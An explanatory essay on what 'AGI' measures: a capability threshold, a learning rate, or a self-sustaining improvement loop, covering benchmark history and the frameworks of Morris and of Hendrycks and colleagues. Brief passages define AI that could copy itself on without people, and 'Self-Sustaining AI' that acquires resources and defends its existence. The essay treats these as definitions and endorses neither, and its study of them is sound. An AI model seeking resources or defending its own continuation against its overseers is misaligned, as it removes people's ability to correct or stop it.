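# What the Label AGI Measures: A Capability Threshold, a Rate of Improvement or a Self-Sustaining Loop

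## What are the three things the label AGI can mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a label for artificial intelligence with broad, human-like ability, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Several AI companies name AGI as their goal, and forecasters predict when it will arrive.

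People use the label AGI to mean different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes AGI as a family of related concepts and lists eight definitions. These include the ability to do most paid work at human level, the ability to automate AI research, and an effect on society as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Language models drafted most of the report, and its authors checked it.

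The meaning can also shift during a conversation. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra recalled a panel whose members expected AI to match the best human experts at everything within five years, and also to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When she pressed some of them on the tension between these predictions, they dropped the moderator's demanding definition and said that we "kind of already have AGI".

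People who use the label AGI may mean that a system has reached a certain level of ability, that AI's abilities are rising at a certain speed, or that AI now drives its own improvement.

### A level, a speed and a cause

C denotes a system's ability, and C(t) its value at time t. Treating ability as one number is a major simplification, but it makes the three claims easy to tell apart.

On the threshold reading, AGI arrives when ability, C, reaches a set mark. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of AI development, defines this as a first-crossing time, the earliest t at which C is at or above the mark. The paper sets the mark at 0.5, on a scale from present ability (0) to the limit of the current research approach (1), but describes this value as only illustrative. Progress before or after the crossing doesn't affect whether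 a system counts as AGI, so one that reaches the mark after thirty years of slow improvement qualifies, as does one that reaches it suddenly. In practice, people usually look for the crossing with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

The rate reading concerns how fast capability improves, which is the slope of the curve, dC/dt. Capability can rise quickly while far below any human threshold, or be above the threshold and not rise at all. Some economists have defined a related idea by its rate. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) cites William Nordhaus's definition of the "Singularity" as the time when economic growth crosses 20 percent a year, which is also a threshold, but for a rate.

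The loop reading concerns why C rises. Suppose the best systems of two laboratories both score 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years. The first laboratory, Northside, doubled its researchers and chips every year, and its AI did none of the research. The other, Southside, kept its staff and chips constant while each year's system did more of the work on the next. Only Southside has an improvement loop, in which AI helps to make better AI, which then helps more. Burtsev makes the same point with a formal model, in which rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Money and people can produce rapid progress without a loop, and a loop can start too slowly for anyone to notice. Test scores therefore can't establish whether a loop exists without evidence of how much of the research AI did.

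### Two rates that people confuse

"Rate" has two senses here. A system's learning rate is how much new skill it gains from a given amount of experience, measured per example or per attempt. (Engineers also use "learning rate" for an unrelated setting in the training procedure.) The field's rate of progress is how quickly the best available systems improve from one release to the next, measured in ability per calendar year.

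In 2019, François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle benchmarks, made the rate at which a system learns central to his account of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a recent benchmark in that series. A system enters an unfamiliar interactive environment and must explore it and infer the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the previous year's competition, treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing.

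Measuring the progress of the field requires a different kind of data. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied together and rounded down, these rates give roughly a tenfold yearly increase in what the report calls effective compute. These are inputs to ability, and how much they increase it is less certain. All of that growth could continue even if no individual system learned anything after its release. A company trains a model, freezes it, sells it, and some months later replaces it with a better one. The product seems to customers to be learning, although no model in the series changes after its release.

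Continual learning means gaining and keeping new knowledge or skills after training has ended, which the frozen model cannot do. It differs from learning quickly, since a system might pick up a rule from three demonstrations and lose it when the session closes. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether AI systems can reuse the puzzle rules they infer, takes "skill acquisition" in Chollet's sense to mean inference within a single task and explicitly leaves out continual learning.

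### Two meanings of "self-sustaining"

The vocabulary is even less settled on the loop reading. According to a 2026 research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, everyone agrees that "recursive self-improvement" refers to AI feeding back into the making of better AI. Some people apply the term to any such feedback, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential (the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising), and others only to development with no human help. The note abandons it as a technical term. *When AI builds itself*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026, keeps the term for the fully autonomous case and adds, "We are not there yet".

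In a closed loop, no human does any of the research, whereas a self-sustaining loop can keep or raise its pace without increases in outside inputs such as people, chips and money. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but their definition of a self-sustaining loop is slightly stricter because it requires progress to accelerate. They trace the confusion between the two to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. His conclusion does not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

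In a hypothetical laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, AI does all the research. In the first year the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the one before, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. The loop is closed, but progress is slowing. If each doubling instead took only one and a half times as much research as the last, the next would take nine months and the one after it less than seven. A self-sustaining loop could also include people, as long as progress did not depend on hiring ever more of them. Burtsev likewise counts human researchers as part of the system whose feedback he models.

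Self-sufficient AI is a different concept. It means AI that could keep itself running, supplied and copied without people. Cotra proposed such a milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026, partly because she finds "AGI" too vague to be worth arguing over. A population of AI systems would meet her definition if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz and build chip factories. She expects that such a population could also train much more capable successors, but she leaves that out of the definition to keep the requirements minimal.

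The two ideas are easy to confuse because both are called "self-sustaining". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use "Self-Sustaining AI" for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, which is close to Cotra's idea. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining" for the pace of improvement. A laboratory could have a self-sustaining loop in its software while people still run every power station that supplies it.

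### Three imagined systems

Consider three systems, none of which exists.

The Graduate matches an educated adult on every test of what a person knows or can work out in one sitting, but it never learns anything new. An employer who explains the office filing system on Monday has to explain it again on Tuesday. It can't do research, because a months-long project depends on remembering last week's results.

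The Apprentice does badly on the same tests on the day of its release. But within a week of starting any job, it does the work as well as an ordinary employee, and it keeps what it has learned.

The Builder can do AI research but cannot do anything else, such as draft a letter or plan a holiday. Without human help, it designs a successor that is better at AI research, and that successor does the same.

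| System | Passes the human-level tests at release | Learns new work quickly | Makes better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate | Yes | No | No |
| Apprentice | No | Yes | Only if someone trains it as an AI researcher |
| Builder | No | No | Yes |

Someone who defines AGI as a capability threshold will pick the Graduate. Someone who defines it by how fast a system learns will pick the Apprentice, and someone who defines it as a self-sustaining loop will pick the Builder. They could agree on every fact about the three machines and still disagree about which one is AGI.

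The choices are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Whether the Graduate passes depends on which tests are used. Hendrycks and colleagues test the storage of new long-term memories, and the Graduate would score zero on that part. After a year, the Apprentice would have experience of some fifty jobs, so it might pass a threshold test in December that it failed in January. The Builder's loop is closed, but whether it is self-sustaining depends on how much harder each new successor is to design, which the description doesn't specify.

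Its successors might also never get better at anything besides improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by splitting C into a narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, and a broad one, which matters for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capability has to feed back into better algorithms for the loop to run. They think progress on narrow tasks might eventually lead to progress on broader work, but the loop doesn't guarantee it.

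The field's rate of progress does not distinguish any of the three systems, because it is not a property of a single system. If the Graduate replaced a model that scored half as well six months earlier, the field is moving fast, but that is a fact about the two models together. None of the three systems is self-sufficient either, since they all stop without electricity.

### What one number leaves out

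Calculating a value for C requires combining many tasks, and the choices made along the way affect the result. Burtsev's method is to choose a panel of tasks, fix how much error to tolerate, work out how many times cheaper each task has become to complete since some starting date, and average the logarithms of those numbers with a chosen set of weights. If the panel has two equally weighted tasks, C rises by the same amount whether both become ten times cheaper or one becomes a hundred times cheaper and the other does not improve. Burtsev says that his quantity is "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence".

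Present systems usually have lopsided profiles. A profile that is superhuman on some tasks and subhuman on others is commonly called jagged ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 percent overall on their scale but zero on storing new memories. Its total would make it look nearly human, but they say it would suffer from a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

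Two other common candidates for measuring C are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Cunningham and colleagues give both as examples, but warn that both have flaws. No value of C shows whether anyone has put the system to use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability first existing, its use in ordinary products, and any measurable effect on society.

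The phrase "the system" could mean the model alone or the model with its harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. Suppose an engineer gives the Graduate a harness that saves its notes every evening and loads them the next morning. The Graduate could then still use the filing system on Tuesday, although the model itself had not changed. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a "capability contortion", their term for using a strength to cover for a weakness, as when a model rereads a very long text because it cannot remember it. An evaluator who tested the Graduate with the notes would report a different value of C for the same model than one who tested it without them.

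## How did descriptions of a general mind give way to test scores?

Judging a machine by a test is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would make as many mistakes if a machine took the man's place.

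Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with storage for about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This is a capability threshold, but it measures resemblance to a person rather than usefulness. In one of Turing's sample dialogues, the witness takes half a minute to add two five-digit numbers and gets the sum wrong. Turing conceded that a machine might fail the game because it thought in a way very unlike a person, but he said nobody need worry about this if some machine did pass. A pass would therefore count for much more than a failure.

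### The child machine

In the same paper, Turing proposed a way to build such a machine. He produced roughly a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write a program for an adult mind by hand. He suggested programming something like a child's mind instead, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it.

Turing proposed that an experimenter build one child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

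The teaching would partly use rewards and punishments. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely to. But Turing noted that if a pupil is taught only this way, the amount of information it receives can't exceed the number of signals, which would make any long lesson very slow. He therefore also wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a symbolic language. He had already taught one simple machine a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

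Turing described two ways to judge machines. The imitation game tests a finished machine, which could pass without having learned anything. Turing's experimenter instead compares child machines by how well they learn, which is close to the modern idea of a system's learning rate.

Turing also raised a question about feedback. He suggested that in most human minds an idea leads on average to less than one further idea, like a neutron entering a pile of uranium too small for a chain reaction. In a few minds one idea sets off a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" in this sense. This chain reaction takes place among the ideas of one mind and doesn't involve a machine designing a better machine.

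### A theory of mind with no pass mark

Early AI researchers mostly tried to program an adult mind. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the field's interest in generality partly to the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and colleagues presented in the late 1950s. The program compared its current situation with a goal and searched for steps that would reduce the difference. It failed as a general reasoner, but researchers at the time blamed the implementation and kept pursuing generality.

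Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, with no central reasoner. Each agent is so simple that it needs no intelligence of its own. Agents combine into agencies, which can do things that no single agent can. For example, an agency that stacks toy blocks has separate agents for finding, grasping and releasing a block, none of which contains a concept of a tower. Agencies can manage other agencies, but a managing agency works only from summaries because it could not process every detail of what the others do.

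In Minsky's theory, memory works through K-lines (short for "knowledge lines"). When someone solves a problem, a K-line attaches to the agents that were active at the time. Activating it later switches those agents on again and returns the mind to something like its earlier state. Minsky illustrated this with an example from a student, Kenneth Haase. If you smear your hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle, every tool you use will carry a red mark, and you can take out the red tools for the next repair. A memory, on this view, restores a useful state of mind and doesn't need to include a description of what happened.

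For mental growth, the book relies on a principle from Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert, that many of the most important steps consist of new ways to manage existing skills. *Papert's Principle*, a page from the paperback edition (Minsky, 1988), applies it to how children compare quantities. When an adult pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, young children usually think there is now more water. Minsky's explanation is that the child has agents that respond to height, to width, and to whether anyone has added or spilled water, but the agent for height overrides the others. The older child gains a new manager for appearances, which signals "more" when the water is taller, "less" when it is thinner, and nothing when it is both. The decision then passes to the agent that has registered that nobody added or spilled any water.

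A psychologist who tested the child before and after would see the answer change from wrong to right, although the agents for height and width are the same. A test score can therefore rise suddenly without showing what changed in the child's mind, which is what Minsky wanted to explain.

But Minsky's theory describes how a mind might work and grow without specifying how many agents a general mind needs or what it must be able to do. If two research groups had each claimed to have built a society of agents, they could not have used the book to determine whose was better. Nobody was yet using the term AGI, so Minsky could not have asked whether his society of agents would qualify.

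### Two inventions of the term AGI

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an uncontrollable arms race. He described "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such a system only had to replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, and didn't have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

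This definition is mostly a threshold of usefulness. But Gubrud doubted that real systems would ever match human ability exactly, and expected them to develop in "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". This is a good early description of jagged ability.

The term didn't catch on, and a different group later reinvented it. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI". They feared the title would offend people by implying that everyone else's AI was fake. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel recalled that he found the phrase short on "pizazz" but had nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

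Goertzel gave his recollections long after the event, but a document from the time supports them. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) lists his paper as forthcoming in a volume called "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". The phrase was therefore in the planned subtitle by 2002, and it became the title when the book came out.

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, used the label to distinguish their work from "narrow AI", meaning programs that do a single job, such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases. Under what they call a loose definition, AGI systems must have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. The systems must also be able "to learn to solve new problems" that they did not know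 about "at the time of their creation".

That last clause would exclude the imagined Graduate, which never learns anything new, while the Apprentice would be more likely to qualify as an AGI. In a talk the same year, Goertzel (2007) emphasized learning even more, describing an AGI as a system with the capacity "to reflect on itself, to creatively learn and adapt".

Goertzel and Pennachin also rejected the name "human-level intelligence", which some academic workshops had begun to use. They argued that people are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so it is hard to say what "human-level" would mean for a machine built on other principles. The people who popularised the term AGI therefore meant it partly as an alternative to the human standard that most later definitions use. Their definition was less precise as a result, because nobody can look at a system and determine whether its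 self-understanding is "reasonable" or whether it has met enough "variety".

### Jobs, coffee and economic value

Paid work is a more concrete measure, and an old one. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005) to replace Turing's game with an "employment test". The score is the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. If machines could do 400 out of 1,000 kinds of job, the score would be 40 percent.

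But four hundred separate programs would get the same score as one versatile machine. Nilsson saw this problem and argued against building special-purpose systems. He wanted an educable system that starts with limited built-in abilities and learns whichever job it is given, much like Turing's child machine. He therefore hoped machines would pass the test mainly by learning, although learning did not count toward the score.

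Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and AGI researchers, including Goertzel, adopted his remark as a test. The robot has to find the coffee machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out what the buttons do. Every kitchen is different, so it can't rely on a memorised routine and has to learn a little on the spot. The test also requires a body, which would rule out any system that only reads and writes.

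OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This is a higher standard than Nilsson's test, which required only that a machine do a job acceptably, and it adds autonomy as a requirement. The definition doesn't require the system to learn, so a machine that arrived with every skill already in place would qualify.

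The Charter doesn't specify whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones, whether "work" includes physical labour, or who would count the jobs. The jobs people do also change as machines take over work. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, and machines now do much of that work better than they could, but people don't think farm machinery brought the world close to AGI. A count based on the jobs of 2018 could give a different answer from one based on the jobs people still do when the system appears.

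### Why benchmarks won

Unlike these criteria, benchmarks gave researchers specific work to do. They originated outside the search for general intelligence. Raji and colleagues recount that "benchmark" first meant a program that buyers ran on several computers to decide which to purchase. By 1976 the US government was using libraries of such programs when it bought equipment.

Funders helped bring the practice into AI. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) draw on interviews and computational analysis to argue that, until the late 1980s, researchers and their funders treated AI as a basic science and judged it by peer review and theoretical agreement. Disappointing results led funders to cut back, and the US government then steered the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest.

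The main instrument was the Common Task Framework, which Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, promoted from the mid-1980s. It answered the engineer John Pierce, who had accused speech researchers of being taken in by attractive theories. The framework has three parts:

- a public set of training examples with the correct answers attached
- competitors who each use those examples to build a system that predicts the answers
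- a referee who scores the systems on examples that the competitors have not seen

DARPA had "both the authority and the resources" to make this the norm, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Funders could now judge a project's progress without understanding the theory behind it. Raji and colleagues report that speech and translation groups, which had been getting new results about twice a year, could now evaluate an idea every hour.

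Shared tests also made results comparable. Before the US government created a common face recognition database in 1993, few groups tested their programs on the same pictures, so nobody could say whose program was best. In the late 1980s, David Aha, a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine, started a repository there that let anyone download standard datasets. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, says this repository helped make datasets the field's standard benchmarks.

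Researchers then began to compete on public rankings. The most influential contest used ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Its results persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that there was a stigma around deep learning and that the field might have taken many more years to accept it without such benchmarks. His example is a good argument for benchmarks, because public scores let researchers show that an unpopular method outperformed a popular one.

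Koch and Peterson warn of an "epistemic monoculture", a field in which nearly everyone uses one method because one kind of evaluation rewards it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI testing, quotes their explanation that if only a top score earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Raji and colleagues describe a similar effect in the 1960s, when chess drew researchers towards methods for searching through possible moves and away from other problems. This is compatible with Wilson's point, because a benchmark can help a new method that already scores well on it but not one that needs ten years of poor scores first.

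### From narrow tasks to "general" ones

Scoring speech recognition is fairly straightforward, since someone can check the transcript against what the speaker said. Researchers later applied the same format to "general" abilities such as understanding language. Raji and colleagues object to this on grounds of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

Raji and colleagues' main example is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks from 2018. Its creators collected about thirty proposals from colleagues and cut the list to nine tasks. They dropped proposals that had licensing problems, complicated formats or "insufficient headroom", meaning that existing systems already did too well on them. They did not use a theory of language to choose the tasks, which barely tested how meaning depends on context. Raji and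 colleagues accept that a good score shows that a system can handle those nine tasks, but deny that it shows general language understanding.

ImageNet has comparable gaps. Its creators took the categories from an existing dictionary database, and 45 percent of the pictures in the 2011 version came from the United States, compared with about 1 percent each from China and India. Raji and colleagues conclude that adding more data wouldn't solve the problem, because no finite collection can represent everything. They recommend benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks, and methods such as audits and error analysis for broader questions. Scores on broad benchmarks could still be useful evidence of general ability, though. An exam also samples only part of a subject, but it can predict how well a student will do on the rest. Researchers have to check case by case whether a benchmark predicts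 anything beyond itself.

### The moving bar

Within about a year of GLUE's release, systems had scored above its human baseline. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with harder tasks. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE too, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Hardly anyone concluded that general AI was close, and researchers kept writing harder tests.

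Similar things had happened before, with chess and with Turing's own game. Turing had mentioned chess as a possible place to start. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and ten years later Goertzel and Pennachin listed chess programs as a standard example of narrow AI. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a human character, interrogators picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Turing had predicted only that they would be wrong at least 30 percent of the time, but the result still did not settle whether AGI had arrived.

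AI researchers have complained for decades that people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The usual defence is that each test was only a stand-in for general ability, and that a machine passing it in an unexpected way shows it was a poor one. This defence is convincing for chess, since Deep Blue could do nothing else. It is weaker for language, because the BERT model, which first showed its strength on the GLUE benchmark, was a step towards systems that handle many tasks, even if GLUE didn't measure understanding.

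The way people design benchmarks also makes some raising of the bar inevitable. Under its headroom rule, GLUE used tasks that machines were still failing. The gap between people and machines on such a test is widest on the day of release, partly because the designers chose tasks that would make it wide. When the gap closes, machines can do those tasks, but the tasks were never a random sample of what people can do, so raising the bar afterwards is not necessarily cheating. That charge is fairer against critics who never say beforehand what result would change their minds.

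### Did concepts really give way to thresholds?

Minsky does not fit neatly into a history in which AI began with ideas about minds and ended with pass marks. In November 1970, sixteen years before *The Society of Mind*, *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist within three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight.

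That list of feats sets a threshold. The quotation goes on to claim that the machine would educate itself "with fantastic speed" and reach genius level within months. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him, so the passage is weak evidence of what he believed. But it shows that a popular account of AI in 1970 could include both a threshold and a rate of learning.

The idea of a self-improvement loop is just as old. In 1965, the year of Simon's forecast about work, Good described machines that design better machines. Gubrud's 1997 paper also discusses AI that helps improve itself and produces an "explosion of intelligence", but it treats this as a consequence of reaching the human level, not as part of his definition. Goertzel and Pennachin's book includes a chapter by Jürgen Schmidhuber on the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once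 it has proved the change worthwhile.

The three readings have existed together for about sixty years, so the order in which people thought of them can't explain why thresholds became dominant. Koch and Peterson's history suggests that thresholds did so because they fitted a system of shared datasets, referees and rankings that funders were willing to pay for. Nobody built anything comparable for measuring how fast a system learns until much later, when Chollet based his puzzles on it. A loop that runs through a whole laboratory is also hard to score in a contest.

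The early benchmarks measured learning in one respect. Under the Common Task Framework, every competitor received the same training examples, so the scores compared how much each method had learned from them. That stopped being true when companies began to train models on whatever text they could collect and had only the test in common. A higher score could then come from a better learning method or from more data. Some of the shift from measuring learning to measuring capability thresholds therefore happened within benchmarking itself.

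Some later tests are again based on theory. According to Fortune (2026), the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues divides general intelligence into ten domains drawn from a psychological model of human cognition.

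## How do capability thresholds work, and do they ignore learning?

Hendrycks and colleagues published that framework in October 2025. Researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a different kind of threshold in 2023, in a paper they revised in September 2025. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024, titled *Position*) compares nine existing definitions and sets out a scale for grading AI systems.

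The two frameworks differ on which tasks count, which people to compare a system with, and how to combine the results. Those choices also determine how much a system's rating drops if it cannot learn.

### Levels on a grid

The nine definitions include Turing's game, the OpenAI Charter, and a claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they could handle so many topics, languages and kinds of task. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth matters, but object that a model which writes code without reliably getting it right is not yet good enough at it. From comparisons like this they draw six principles:

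- Capabilities count and processes don't. A system doesn't have to think as people do, or be conscious, as long as it can do the tasks.
- A system must be both broad and good at what it does.
- It must manage cognitive tasks and also metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills make it more general but aren't necessary.
- Being able to do the tasks is enough. A system that nobody deploys, for legal or ethical reasons, can still be AGI.
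- Test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score automatically.
- A definition should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

The rule about processes is partly practical, because researchers have no agreed way to detect consciousness but can check whether a system did a task. Morris and colleagues allow that future definitions might include processes if researchers get better at reading a model's internal workings.

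The scale is a grid. The rows give the level of performance, and the columns separate narrow systems, which do one clearly defined kind of task, from general ones. Level 0 is for tools that aren't AI, such as a calculator.

| Level | Minimum performance | Example of a narrow system | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
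| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

An examiner grades a general system by comparing it on each task with adults who have the relevant skill, then finding the highest level it reaches on most tasks. For English writing, those adults are literate and fluent in English. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging AGI overall. The 2025 revision still shows no general system above that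 level, but its examples are the models of 2023, so it doesn't assess newer ones.

Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches most earlier definitions, and that the OpenAI Charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, which they describe as median human level on most cognitive tasks. But Morris and colleagues set a higher standard, the median *skilled* adult. The typical adult can't write a computer program or draft a contract, so a system that only matched the typical adult would fall short of Competent on both tasks. If the list of tasks included many specialised skills, hardly any human would qualify as Competent either.

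There is not yet a list of tasks for testing whether a system is AGI. Morris and colleagues don't propose a benchmark, and they hesitate to say what share of the tasks a system would have to pass. They expect it to be very high but below 100 percent, because people are generally intelligent without being consistent at everything. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Ruling a system out is easier, since testers only need to find some tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

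Generality is also all or nothing on this grid, so its two columns can't show the difference between a system that handles a dozen kinds of work and one that handles a thousand. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the all-or-nothing treatment and proposed five levels of generality instead.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

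Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They specify which abilities to test, taking the list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below that, and more than eighty narrow abilities at the bottom.

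A standard version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, and based their ten on the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 percent, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

The tests resemble those that psychologists give to people. One working-memory task is to add a number to a short list and then reverse the list. In a card-sorting task, the system hears only whether each guess was right or wrong, and has to infer the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models these marks:

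| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

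Ten of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Its speed score didn't improve, partly because GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. Its scores for both kinds of long-term memory didn't improve either.

These results are from 2025, and later ones are hard to find. In August 2026, the web page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for their definition still listed only these two totals, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also relies on their published scores. The 57 percent is therefore the score of one 2025 model, and the best systems of late 2026 might score very differently.

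Two graders might also reach different totals for the same model, because the framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone may grade a system with the best tests available at the time. Leaving the questions open does make it harder for a company to train a model on them in advance.

Tests designed for people may also mean something different when a machine takes them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so a psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a few hours of testing. AI models showed a similar pattern for a while. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that a single underlying factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation between models on a set of four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, but only 64 percent after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. A high score on the tested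 abilities is therefore weaker evidence about untested ones than it used to be, at least on those four benchmarks.

### One set of marks, several totals

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine that its weakest parts hold back. But their total score is a plain sum, so strength in one area can offset weakness in another. A model with perfect mathematics and no memory gets the same ten points from those two areas as a model that earns half marks in both.

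Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to scoring AGI by the ordinary average of a model's marks. The alternative is to combine the same marks by a rule that lowers the score when abilities are uneven. As fractions of full marks, GPT-5's results are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and their ordinary average is 57 percent. If the weakest ability sets the score, GPT-5 gets 0 percent, because it stored no long-term memories. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten numbers together and takes the tenth root, also gives 0 percent, because one of the numbers is zero.

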